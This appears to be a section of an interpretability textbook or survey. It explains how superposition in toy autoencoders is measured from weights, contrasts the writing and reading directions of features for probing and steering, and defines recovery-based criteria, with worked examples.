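Guo and colleagues counted the represented features in their networks from the lengths of the columns of $W$, without looking at any hidden activations. They followed the 2022 paper, in which Elhage and colleagues judged what a network represents mostly by its trained weights. That paper used four such tests: the length of a feature's column, its overlap with the other columns, a ratio of the two called feature dimensionality, and whether the overlap matrix $W^TW$ is invertible. The tests show how a network divides its hidden dimensions among the features. They can't show whether a decoder could recover a feature's value from $h$, because some networks that make this possible have the same test results as networks that don't.

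### The length of a column

Elhage and colleagues state that the length $\lVert W_i \rVert$ determines whether the network represents feature $i$. This is exactly right in one direction. If the length is zero, $h$ contains no information about the feature, so the network does not represent it.

A non-zero column is harder to judge. A length of 1 counts as full representation because the feature then enters its own output with a weight of $\lVert W_i \rVert^2 = 1$. For shorter columns, researchers have to choose a cut-off. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) counts a feature as represented if its column has a length of at least 0.01. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, uses a squared length of 0.1, which is a length of about 0.32. A feature whose column has length 0.1 is therefore represented under the first cut-off but not the second. In a tied network,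 a column of that length passes on one hundredth of the feature's value, and a column of length 0.01 passes on one ten-thousandth.

The choice often makes little difference, because training tends to leave a gap in column lengths. In networks with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found lengths close to either 0 or 1 across a range of widths and data distributions. The narrow networks of Guo and colleagues had the same gap. The lengths are less clearly separated when features differ in frequency, because more common features then have longer columns, even among represented features.

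Adding up the squared lengths of all the columns gives a rough count of the represented features. Dividing $m$ by this sum gives what Elhage and colleagues call "dimensions per feature". The count is rough because some arrangements need columns longer than 1. In the pentagon with the lowest error for one active feature, each column has a squared length of about 1.37 to make up for the bias, so the five features count as 6.9. The participation ratio used by Guo and colleagues avoids this problem because it does not change when all the columns grow by the same factor.

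### Overlap with the other directions

A long column may still share its direction with others. To measure this, Elhage and colleagues project every other column onto the direction of $W_i$ and add up the squares:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2, \qquad \hat W_i = W_i / \lVert W_i \rVert.$$

The sum is 0 if all the other columns are at right angles to $W_i$. *Toy Models of Superposition* interprets a value of 1 or more as a sign that some group of other features can activate the direction $W_i$ as strongly as feature $i$ itself.

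For an antipodal pair of unit columns, the sum of squared overlaps is $(-1)^2 = 1$. For the triangle it is $2 \times (-0.5)^2 = 0.5$, and for the pentagon it is $2 \times 0.309^2 + 2 \times (-0.809)^2 = 1.5$. This sum is a poor guide to error. The pair's sum is twice the triangle's, yet both reconstruct a single active feature perfectly because all their overlaps are negative. Most of the pentagon's sum causes no error for the same reason, and only 0.19 of the 1.5 comes from the two neighbours with positive overlap.

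### Feature dimensionality

The third test combines length and overlap. The dimensionality of feature $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where the sum now includes $j = i$. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator roughly counts how many features share its direction. The result is the fraction of a hidden dimension that the feature has to itself. For a column of zeros, $D_i$ is set to 0.

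The table gives the results of all four tests for columns of length one.

| Arrangement | Squared length | Overlap with others | $D_i$ | $W^TW$ invertible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, each with its own dimension | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Antipodal pair (2 features, 1 dimension) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| Triangle (3 features, 2 dimensions) | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | no |
| Pentagon (5 features, 2 dimensions) | 1 | 3/2 | 2/5 | no |

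Scaling all the columns by the same factor changes the squared length and the overlap but not $D_i$, so each feature in a pentagon with longer arrows still has a dimensionality of 2/5.

### The clusters in a network with 400 features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with $n = 400$ equally important features and $m = 30$ hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They first plotted the average number of dimensions per feature. As the data became sparser, this number stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, rather than falling steadily. At 1/2, the features had formed antipodal pairs.

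Plotting $D_i$ for each feature showed more such levels. The values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and at 0 for features the network had dropped. Each nonzero value corresponds to a geometric arrangement of the features. Four features at the corners of a tetrahedron share three dimensions, so each has 3/4. Triangles give 2/3, antipodal pairs 1/2 and pentagons 2/5. Eight features in three dimensions give 3/8 and form a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

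Triangles and tetrahedra appeared in a 30-dimensional space because the network split the space into small subspaces at right angles to each other and placed a separate shape in each, so features in different subspaces do not interfere. Some familiar solids break up in this way too. A triangular bipyramid, which has five corners in three dimensions, consists of a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair on the axis through it. The plot therefore shows points at 2/3 for the triangle's features and 1/2 for the pair's, rather than a single cluster at 3/5. The shares add up to the solid's three dimensions, since $3 \times 2/3 + 2 \times 1/2 = 3$.

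For dense data, the average was close to 1, but there was no cluster at 1. Elhage and colleagues explain that when features are dense and equally important, representing single features has no advantage over representing mixtures of them, so the network fills its 30 dimensions with arbitrary mixtures. The squared lengths of the 400 columns still add up to about 30, an average of only 0.075 each. In this case the sum gives the number of dimensions in use, but hardly any feature has a dimension of its own.

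The levels also appear during training. In one network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, the dimensionality of individual features jumped from one value to another at the same moments that the loss dropped. But Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes might be partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

### Why the shares add up to at most $m$

The capacity that Scherlis and colleagues define for a feature is

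$$C_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

As Shi and colleagues point out, multiplying the numerator and denominator of $D_i$ by $\lVert W_i \rVert^2$ gives this expression, so capacity and feature dimensionality are the same quantity. Others have since used it as a general measure of interference. For example, *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) calculates it for networks trained on Boolean tasks to test whether adding neurons makes the features less entangled.

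Elhage and colleagues had noticed that the dimensionalities add up to about $m$ when the network packs its features efficiently. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never exceed $m$. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a shorter proof. Let $F = WW^T$, and suppose that the columns of $W$ span the hidden space, so that $F$ is invertible. The denominator of $C_i$ equals $W_i^T F W_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

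$$\lVert W_i \rVert^4 \le (W_i^T F W_i)\,(W_i^T F^{-1} W_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_i \le W_i^T F^{-1} W_i.$$

Summed over all features, the right-hand side is the trace of $F^{-1}F$, the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which is $m$.

The total reaches $m$ only if every non-zero column is an eigenvector of $F$, so that $F W_i = \lambda W_i$ for some number $\lambda$. Columns with different values of $\lambda$ are at right angles. Columns with the same $\lambda$ spread evenly over their own subspace, forming a tight frame, and each has a share $D_i = \lVert W_i \rVert^2 / \lambda$. The shares in a $d$-dimensional subspace add up to $d$. If the subspace contains $k$ columns of equal length, each has a share of $d/k$, which accounts for every fraction in the plot.

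Ivanov and colleagues checked whether trained networks reach the limit. They trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities added up to approximately $m$ in every model, and the small shortfalls were mostly at high sparsity. The theorem explains why the fractions in the 2022 paper occur, but it doesn't fully determine the shapes, because columns can spread evenly over a subspace in many ways. Ivanov and colleagues call it a complete account of the shapes, but they also say that only simplexes (the pair, the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional relatives) follow from the number of features and dimensions alone.

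The theorem also helps explain why capacity varies smoothly with importance in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues but stays near 1/2 over a large region in the autoencoder. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large block. This block can divide its capacity among them in any proportion, but the proportions fix the relative lengths of their columns. The autoencoder tends to form many small blocks. Each block can have columns of a different length, but its features' capacities have to add up to a whole number of dimensions.

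### Long columns with a small share

A low dimensionality does not mean the network has dropped a feature. Bal trained toy models with 160 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions at a sparsity of 0.99, and every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08, below the 0.1 that Bal had chosen as a sign of a missing feature. Yet the weight matrix's columns had a mean squared length of 1.40, and the loss was 0.136, whereas a network that always output each feature's average would have had a loss of about 0.53.

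Part of the puzzle comes from Bal's formula, which leaves out the step that scales $W_i$ to length one. Restoring that step raises 0.08 to about 0.11. With eight features for every dimension, the average cannot exceed $20/160 = 0.125$, so the features had nearly the largest equal share possible. The altered formula probably also explains Bal's result that all 160 features had a dedicated dimension on dense data. With the scaling step included, at most 22 features can have $D_i$ above 0.9 in twenty dimensions. Without it, the formula gives 1 for every column, however short, in the arbitrary mixtures that networks learn from dense data.

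Bal's general warning that $D_i$ does not measure length is still correct, so length and dimensionality have to be considered together. Suppose two features in two dimensions have columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.001)$. The columns are at right angles, so both features have $D_i = 1$, but with no bias the tied decoder returns the second feature at a millionth of its value.

Training length matters too. With 20 dimensions for 20 features, the features don't need to share dimensions, but after 1,500 training steps at a sparsity of 0.99, about 82% of them were in superposition by Bal's measure. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Very rare features appear in few training examples, so their columns take longer to settle.

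### Is the overlap matrix invertible?

Elhage and colleagues also say that the representation as a whole exhibits superposition if $W^TW$ is not invertible. This happens when some non-zero list of feature values $z$ has no effect on $h$, so that $Wz = 0$. For the antipodal pair, one such list is $(1, 1)$, since equal values cancel. For the triangle, one is $(1, 1, 1)$.

The rule makes sense because if $W^TW$ is invertible, then $x = (W^TW)^{-1}W^Th$, so a linear decoder with its own weights can recover every feature exactly, whatever the data. No other test in the 2022 paper gives as strong a guarantee. But $W^TW$ is an $n \times n$ matrix with rank at most $m$, so it is never invertible when there are more features ($n$) than dimensions ($m$). Every toy model with a bottleneck therefore meets the condition for superposition, even before training.

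The smallest counterexample is $W = [1, 0]$, which gives the whole of one dimension to feature 1 and drops feature 2. Nothing overlaps, and Elhage and colleagues themselves treat this solution as the alternative to superposition. Yet

$$W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

is not invertible, because changing feature 2 has no effect on $h$. The same goes for their linear model, which keeps five of its 20 features.

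Deleting the columns of dropped features first repairs the rule. $W = [1, 0]$ then becomes $[1]$, whose overlap matrix is invertible, while the pentagon's is still not. The repaired rule depends on the length test to decide which columns to delete, and it ignores overlap between linearly independent directions. For example, the columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a dot product of 0.6, but their overlap matrix is invertible. Classifying this case as not superposition fits the definition of superposition as more features than dimensions, although the two features would still interfere in the tied decoder's output.

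### Two features with the same output

A network can satisfy even the repaired rule without distinguishing its features. In the same-sign solution that Tom McGrath found for two features in one dimension, which he called the "confused feature" regime, both weights are close to $1/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden activation is then $h = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and both outputs equal $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Because the inputs $(0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8)$ both give $h = 0.57$, no decoder could tell them apart, and this network outputs $(0.4, 0.4)$ for both.

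The weights do not look like a failure. Both columns have a squared length of 1/2, well above either of the cut-offs for a dropped feature. Each feature has a dimensionality of

$$D_i = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

the same as in an antipodal pair. The shares add up to 1, so the network uses its single dimension fully.

This solution suits dense data because the average of the two features is a fair guess for each when both are always active. With equal importances and uniform active values, its total error equals that of keeping one feature and outputting the other's average, so it also has a lower error than the antipodal pair when $p > 4/7$. At $p = 1$ its error is $1/12$, compared with $1/3$ for the pair.

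$D_i$ is the same for both solutions because it squares the dot products, which discards their sign. As an appendix by Scherlis and colleagues makes clear, if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $D_i$ is the squared correlation between $x_i$ and the tied readout $W_i \cdot h$, before any bias or ReLU. For a linear readout, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are equally good, since half the variance of either comes from feature 1. $x_1 - x_2$ is better only because the features are never negative and the ReLU can use the sign of $h$ to tell which of them is active.

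The same problem arises with four features in a plane. Let $W_1 = (1, 0)$ and $W_2 = (0, 1)$, and let $W_3$ and $W_4$ be the same two arrows turned by an angle $\theta$. All four tests give the same results for every $\theta$: each column has length one, its summed squared overlap with the others is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, every $D_i$ is 1/2, and $W^TW$ is not invertible. But at 180 degrees the arrows form two antipodal pairs, which let the model reconstruct any single active feature perfectly. At 0 degrees features 1 and 3 have the same direction, as do features 2 and 4, and no decoder can tell the features in each pair apart.

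The full overlap matrix distinguishes the confused solution from the antipodal pair because it keeps the signs. The entry for the two features is $+0.5$ in the confused solution and $-1$ in the antipodal pair. For the network with 400 features, however, Elhage and colleagues drew graphs that connect features by the absolute value of their dot product, which again leaves out the sign.

### When the decoder has its own weights

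With a separate decoder, the scale of $W$ is arbitrary. Dividing $W$ by 1,000 and multiplying the decoder by 1,000 leaves every output unchanged, but columns that had length 1 now have length 0.001 and fall below both cut-offs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) objects to measures based on the sum of squared weights for this reason, and also because they require knowledge of the true features, which nobody has for a real network. The scale was also arbitrary in Elhage and colleagues' network for absolute values, so before plotting it they rescaled each hidden unit so that its largest incoming weight had size 1.

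Scaling all hidden coordinates equally leaves a feature's dimensionality unchanged, but stretching one direction can change it. Suppose we shrink the second hidden coordinate of the triangle to a tenth of its size and let a separate decoder undo the change. The outputs stay the same and $D_1$ remains 2/3, but $D_2$ and $D_3$ fall from 2/3 to about 0.18.

Scherlis and colleagues describe an alternative capacity, $W_i^T F^{-1} W_i$, that avoids this problem. It is the upper bound in the proof above, and it equals $D_i$ when the shares add up to $m$. Invertible changes of the hidden space don't alter it, so it remains 2/3 for all three features of the stretched triangle. But it is no better at detecting confusion, because it gives 1/2 to each feature in both the antipodal pair and McGrath's solution.

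### The same weights on different data

Even with tied weights, the average accuracy of the outputs depends on which inputs occur, and the weights don't show that. Shi and colleagues therefore treat capacity as a description of geometry that doesn't specify a decoder or an accuracy.

How well the antipodal pair $W = [1, -1]$ with zero biases reconstructs its features depends on the data. A network that always outputs each feature's mean has an error equal to the feature's variance. If each feature is active with probability $p = 0.05$, with uniform values, the pair's mean squared error per feature is $p^2/6$, or about 0.0004, which is 2.6% of the variance. If both features are always active, the error per feature is $1/6$, twice the variance of $1/12$, so the constant output would be better. The columns have length one and $D_i$ is 1/2 in both cases.

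## Is a feature's direction the one that writes it or the one that reads it?

The weight tests use the column $W_i$ as the direction of feature $i$. In the tied model this is safe, because the decoder reads each feature along the column that writes it. In other networks, "the direction of feature $i$" could mean $W_i$, the direction in which $h$ moves when $x_i$ grows; the readout direction $v_i$, whose dot product with $h$ best estimates $x_i$; or the direction that the network's own later weights read. When feature directions overlap, these three can differ, and confusing them can lead a researcher to change the wrong features.

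Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation by its writing directions, then argue that it makes features "linearly accessible" because a neuron in the next layer can select any of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats linear writing and linear reading as separate claims. It gives every feature a representation vector, which writes it, and a probe vector, which reads it.

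### Two features in a plane

Take two features and two hidden dimensions, with

$$W_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad W_2 = \big(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

Both columns have length one, and they are 60 degrees apart. A readout along $W_1$ gives $W_1 \cdot h = x_1 + x_2/2$, which is too high by half of feature 2. To isolate feature 1, a readout has to be at right angles to $W_2$ and have a dot product of 1 with $W_1$. The only such vector is

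$$v_1 = \big(1,\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\big),$$

which lies 30 degrees from $W_1$, on the side away from $W_2$. The matching readout for feature 2 is $v_2 = (0,\ 2/\sqrt3)$. Together they recover both features exactly, although the columns overlap. As Garg and colleagues point out, a linear readout needs each $v_i$ to be nearly at right angles to the columns of the *other* features. The columns don't have to be at right angles to each other.

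They also prove that a feature's two directions can be almost perpendicular. A small version of their construction has $W_1 = (1,0,3,0)$ and $W_2 = (0,1,3,0)$, with readouts $v_1 = (1,0,0,3)$ and $v_2 = (0,1,0,3)$. Each readout recovers its own feature exactly, yet the cosine between $W_1$ and $v_1$ is only 0.1. This low value is partly artificial, because the fourth coordinate of $h$ is always zero and so the last entry of $v_1$ has no effect on the output. But even the shortest exact readout has a cosine of only 0.44 with $W_1$.

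The reading direction $v_i$ and the writing direction $W_i$ can be far apart only if at least one of the two vectors is long. An exact readout has $v_i \cdot W_i = 1$, so the cosine of the angle between them is $1/(\lVert v_i \rVert \lVert W_i \rVert)$. Garg and colleagues show that if both lengths are close to 1 and the readout error is small, the two directions must be nearly the same.

### What happens when we add a direction to $h$

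Researchers often steer a network by adding a vector to its hidden activations while it runs. In the example, adding $W_1$ produces exactly the activation that the encoder would have produced if $x_1$ had been larger by 1. The estimate of feature 1 rises by 1 and the estimate of feature 2 doesn't move. Adding $v_1$ has a different effect, because

$$v_1 = \tfrac43 W_1 - \tfrac23 W_2.$$

It raises the estimate of feature 1 by $4/3$ and lowers the estimate of feature 2 by $2/3$. If feature 2 was absent, $h$ now corresponds to a negative amount of it, which no input in the toy model could produce.

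This assumes that we measure the effect with the isolating readouts $v_1$ and $v_2$, but a network's later weights may read along other directions. If they read along $W_1$ and $W_2$, as a tied decoder does, the side effect moves to the other row of the table. The changes are calculated before any bias or ReLU is applied.

| Vector added to $h$ | Change in $v_1 \cdot h$ | Change in $v_2 \cdot h$ | Change in $W_1 \cdot h$ | Change in $W_2 \cdot h$ |
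|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | $+1$ | $0$ | $+1$ | $+1/2$ |
| $v_1$ | $+4/3$ | $-2/3$ | $+1$ | $0$ |

With tied reading, adding $v_1$ changes only the first output, while adding $W_1$ also raises the second by $1/2$. A real increase in $x_1$ would also raise the second output by the same amount, so $W_1$ is the right vector to add to see how the network behaves when feature 1 is stronger. The right vector for changing only one output depends on what the later weights read.

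*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) cites reports that steering one feature in a language model has unintended effects on others. It suggests that some of the overlap between feature directions reflects real relations between meanings. If so, forcing the directions apart would distort the concepts.

### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists encountered this distinction before interpretability researchers did. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the writing direction an activation pattern and the readout direction an extraction filter. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the distractor. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers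 the signal, so the best linear classifier has weights $(1, -1)$. Anyone who assumed that a large weight means a sensor picks up the signal would wrongly conclude that both do. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

In the toy model's terms, the sensors are the two coordinates of $h$, the signal's column is $(1, 0)$ and the distractor's is $(1, 1)$. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and its weights alone don't show which entries do which.

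Haufe and colleagues also give a way to get from a filter to a pattern. For a single readout direction $v$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, v}{\mathrm{Var}(v \cdot h)},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden activations. This is the least-squares answer to the question of how $h$ changes as the estimate $v \cdot h$ changes. If the two features in the plane are uncorrelated and vary equally, applying the formula to $v_1$ gives back $W_1$.

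The formula can also find the writing direction when features outnumber dimensions. If $v_i$ is the least-squares readout of $x_i$, then $\Sigma_h v_i$ equals the covariance of $h$ with $x_i$. When the features are uncorrelated, this covariance is a multiple of $W_i$, regardless of how many features there are. When feature $i$ is correlated with other features, the covariance also includes multiples of their columns of $W$.

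### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a filter, because training fits its weights to predict a property from $h$, not to match how the property changes $h$. Steering needs a pattern, at least if the aim is to imitate a stronger feature. Using one vector for both probing and steering is safe only when the filter and the pattern point in the same direction.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested how far the two directions differ in image classifiers. They compared a network's activations for the same picture with and without a controlled concept, such as a timestamp printed on a picture of a skin lesion. The difference between the two activations is the direction in which the concept moves $h$. In a VGG16 network, the pattern was closer to this direction than a linear classifier's weights were, in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three controlled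 datasets. As expected, the classifier's weights were better at distinguishing pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

The two directions also differ in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from step-by-step solutions and copied each into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They then trained probes to distinguish the states that led to the correct answer from those that didn't. The probes' weights did not point along the difference between the two class means. Pahde and colleagues show that this difference gives the direction of the pattern when there are only two classes.

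Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built their interventions from class means. They rotated a single hidden state towards a direction computed from these means separately for each question, which raised the mean accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. They used the known correct answers to sort the states, so the method can't be used to answer new questions. The result shows that directions built from means can have strong effects, but it doesn't show how well the probe weights would have worked.

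Other researchers still steer with probe weights. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) takes classifiers that separate pairs of emotions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and uses their weight vectors, scaled to length one, as steering directions. Such a vector may well produce the intended emotion, since $v_i \cdot W_i$ is positive for any useful readout, but it may also reduce other features that the classifier learned to subtract.

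In the toy model with independent features, the difference in class means (the mean of $h$ when feature $i$ is active minus the mean when it is absent) is a multiple of $W_i$, because the other features average out. But if feature $j$ tends to be active at the same time as feature $i$, the difference also includes part of $W_j$. This would fit earlier work, cited by *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), reporting that the source dataset often explains the success of steering better than the model does.

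### Reading directions and coordinates

A more basic reason not to add a readout direction to $h$ is that, as with the word embeddings discussed earlier, a network whose later weights are free can use $Mh$ in place of $h$, for any invertible matrix $M$, and give the same outputs. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its predictions stayed the same, but about 28% of the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity among its hidden activations changed.

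Such a change affects the writing and reading directions differently. The column $W_i$ becomes $MW_i$, while the readout direction $v_i$ becomes $(M^{-1})^T v_i$. Their dot product is still 1, but the angle between them can be anything from 0 to just under 90 degrees. In the two-feature example, choosing $M = W^{-1}$ turns the columns into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and each feature's readout direction then equals its column.

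Adding $MW_i$ after the change of coordinates has the same effect on the output as adding $W_i$ before it. This isn't true of the readout direction $v_i$, so the result of steering along it depends on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect what the network computes. In a simple example from Pahde and colleagues, stretching the axis that carried the concept by a factor of 1,000 shrank the classifier's weight on that axis in proportion and turned its weight vector away from the axis, while the pattern stayed on it.

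### How much a free readout gains

With more features than dimensions, no linear readout can isolate every feature, so we have to compare errors. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and a constant in each output takes care of the averages. With readouts $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the linear model's loss, with its benefit and interference terms, becomes

$$\sum_i \Big[(1 - v_i \cdot W_i)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot W_j)^2\Big].$$

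The error depends on the overlaps between readouts and columns, which form the matrix $V^TW$. The overlap matrix $W^TW$ gives the error only if $V = W$.

Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for each case. If the columns have length one and also serve as readouts, the error is at least

$$\frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W^TW$ add up to $n$ and at most $m$ of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/m$. The squared entries of $W^TW$ have the same sum, so subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $n^2/m - n$ for the squared off-diagonal entries. If the readouts $V$ can be chosen freely, the error is at least $n - m$, because $V^TW$ has rank at most $m$ and cannot match the identity matrix in at least $n - m$ dimensions.

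The pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, reaches both error bounds, which are 7.5 and 3. Always outputting the average would give an error of 5, so reading the pentagon along its unit-length columns without a ReLU, which gives 7.5, is worse than ignoring $h$.

In the pentagon, the best free readout for a feature points in the same direction as its column and differs only in length. It is $v_i = \tfrac{m}{n} W_i = 0.4\,W_i$, which returns only 40% of the feature's own value but reduces the interference by the same factor. A tied linear model can do equally well by shrinking its columns to a squared length of 0.4.

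In less regular arrangements the direction changes as well. The general formula for the best linear readout, when the columns span the hidden space, is

$$v_i = F^{-1} W_i, \qquad F = WW^T.$$

For the pentagon, $F$ is 2.5 times the identity, so $F^{-1}$ only rescales vectors. If we add a third feature, $W_3 = (0, 1)$, to the two-feature example, the best readout of feature 1 is about $(0.88, -0.22)$, which is 14 degrees away from $W_1$. The readout of feature 3 is 19 degrees away from $W_3$. $W_2$ is an eigenvector of $F$, so the readout of feature 2 is $0.5\,W_2$, which has the same direction as $W_2$.

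Reading these three features along their unit columns gives an error of 2. If we keep the directions and scale each readout by its own best factor, the error falls to 1.13. Letting the readouts also change direction reduces it to 1, the minimum. Here too, most of the improvement comes from rescaling.

The feature dimensionality $D_i$ is the squared correlation between $x_i$ and $W_i \cdot h$, so the lowest error from reading along the columns is $n - \sum_i D_i$. With readouts free to point in any direction, it is $n - m$. Turning the readouts away from the columns therefore reduces the error by exactly $m - \sum_i D_i$. In the toy models that Ivanov and colleagues trained, this reduction was close to zero, so the column $W_i$ both writes feature $i$ and is close to the best linear direction for reading it.

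### What tying the weights hides

The tied decoder has to read along $W_i$, so training moves the columns into arrangements where that works well. For example, a tied model can perfectly reconstruct two independent features in two dimensions only if their columns are at right angles. With a separate decoder, any two columns that don't lie on one line allow perfect reconstruction, including columns 60 degrees apart, so the reconstruction error doesn't favor right angles.

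The design is therefore why each feature has a single direction and why all the interference can be found in $W^TW$. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) trains a version with separate writing and reading matrices that keeps only the largest outputs. In such a network, two columns of $W$ can overlap heavily without either feature disturbing the other's readout, so a plot of $W^TW$ would suggest interference that isn't there.

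It is harder to tell whether trained language models use one direction or two, because their features are unknown. Some evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations as sparse sums of learned directions. Each learned unit, or latent, has an encoder direction that reads from the activation and a decoder direction that writes to the reconstruction. Garg and colleagues mention confusion over which of the two is the "true" feature direction, but on their account there is no need to choose.

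Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, likewise treat each latent as a pair of directions, one for reading and one for writing. They found the two directions highly aligned in sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models. They still treat reading and writing as distinct operations and note that either direction can be interpretable without the other.

Liu and Deng also compared the encoder (reading) directions with the model's input embeddings, and the decoder (writing) directions with the weights that produce its output words. In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in early layers matched a coherent group of words only through their encoder direction. By the final layer, over half matched one through their decoder direction, and hardly any did through their encoder direction. Someone who looked at only one direction would have missed many of these matches.

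However, a difference between a latent's encoder and decoder directions doesn't prove that the features have two directions. Suppose two features have columns at right angles, feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1, and active features always have the value 1. A sparse autoencoder can use one latent that reads along $W_1 - W_2$ and writes $W_1$, and another that reads along $W_2$ and writes $W_1 + W_2$. It reconstructs every activation with at most one active latent, which training for sparsity rewards. In both latents the reading and writing directions are 45 degrees apart, although one direction per feature would have been enough to both read and write it.

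The first latent also doesn't activate when feature 2 is present, even though feature 1 is present too. Researchers call this failure feature absorption, and *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the encoder to the decoder removes it in toy models. But tying also prevents the autoencoder from correcting for real overlap the way $v_1$ does in the two-feature example.

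## Which feature values can be read back from a hidden activation?

Whether a feature's value can be recovered from $h$ depends on the decoder, which inputs occur, and how much error we accept. A linear readout can't isolate every feature when there are more features than dimensions. But the toy model adds a bias and a ReLU to its linear readout, and a researcher who knows $W$ can run any procedure on $h$.

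### The recovery score

Let $x'_i$ be a decoder's estimate of feature $i$. The decoder's recovery score for that feature is

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - x'_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)},$$

the share of the feature's variance that the decoder reproduces. A score of 1 means that every estimate is exact. A decoder that always outputs the feature's mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For the antipodal pair with uniform active values, the errors given earlier correspond to a score of 0.97 when each feature is active 5% of the time, but $-1$ when both are always active. The score therefore describes a network, a decoder and a data distribution together.

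The best decoder outputs the average of $x_i$ over all the inputs that could have produced $h$. Linear decoders are more limited. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the best linear score for feature $i$ is $W_i^T F^{-1} W_i$, the alternative capacity that Scherlis and colleagues describe. These scores add up to $m$, however rare the features are, so with 20 dimensions at most 21 such features can score 0.95 or more.

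### A definition of superposition that requires recovery

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* builds the recovery score into its definition of superposition. A set of features is in superposition, at a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if it meets two conditions:

1. Each feature's column has a non-zero dot product with the column of at least one other feature in the set.
2. A single decoder reaches a score of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ for every feature in the set.

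The recovery condition excludes McGrath's "confused feature" solution, in which $h$ encodes only the sum of the two features. If the features are independent and have the same distribution, no decoder can score above 1/2 on either.

Two features in two dimensions can satisfy the definition, since a linear decoder recovers both exactly from any two overlapping columns that don't lie on one line. Shi and colleagues add the packing degree to capture the original idea of more features than dimensions. It is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions with a given class of decoder, divided by $m$. A value above 1 means the hidden activation holds more readable features than it has dimensions.

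*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also distinguishes two kinds of superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if some linear decoder reaches the tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only non-linear decoders reach it. The linear scores of independent features with equal variance add up to $m$, so linear decoders can't raise their packing degree above $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. The packing degree of correlated features, such as the words in that paper's bag-of-words experiments, can exceed this limit.

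### The antipodal pair with two decoders

Shi and colleagues apply the definition to two on-off features stored as $h = x_1 - x_2$. The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are on, which has probability $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The best linear decoder scores 1/2 at every $p$. Its estimate of feature 1 is $h/2 + p$. At $p = 0.1$ this gives 0.6 when only feature 1 is on, 0.1 when both are off, and $-0.4$ when only feature 2 is on. The error is therefore 0.4 when exactly one feature is on, and it approaches 0.5 as the features become rarer. The mean squared error and the variance therefore both shrink roughly in proportion to $p$, and their ratio stays the same.

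| $p$ | Best linear decoder | ReLU decoder | Best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The best possible decoder differs from the ReLU decoder only at $h = 0$, where the ReLU decoder outputs zero and the best decoder outputs the probability that both features are on. This difference hardly matters when the features are rare.

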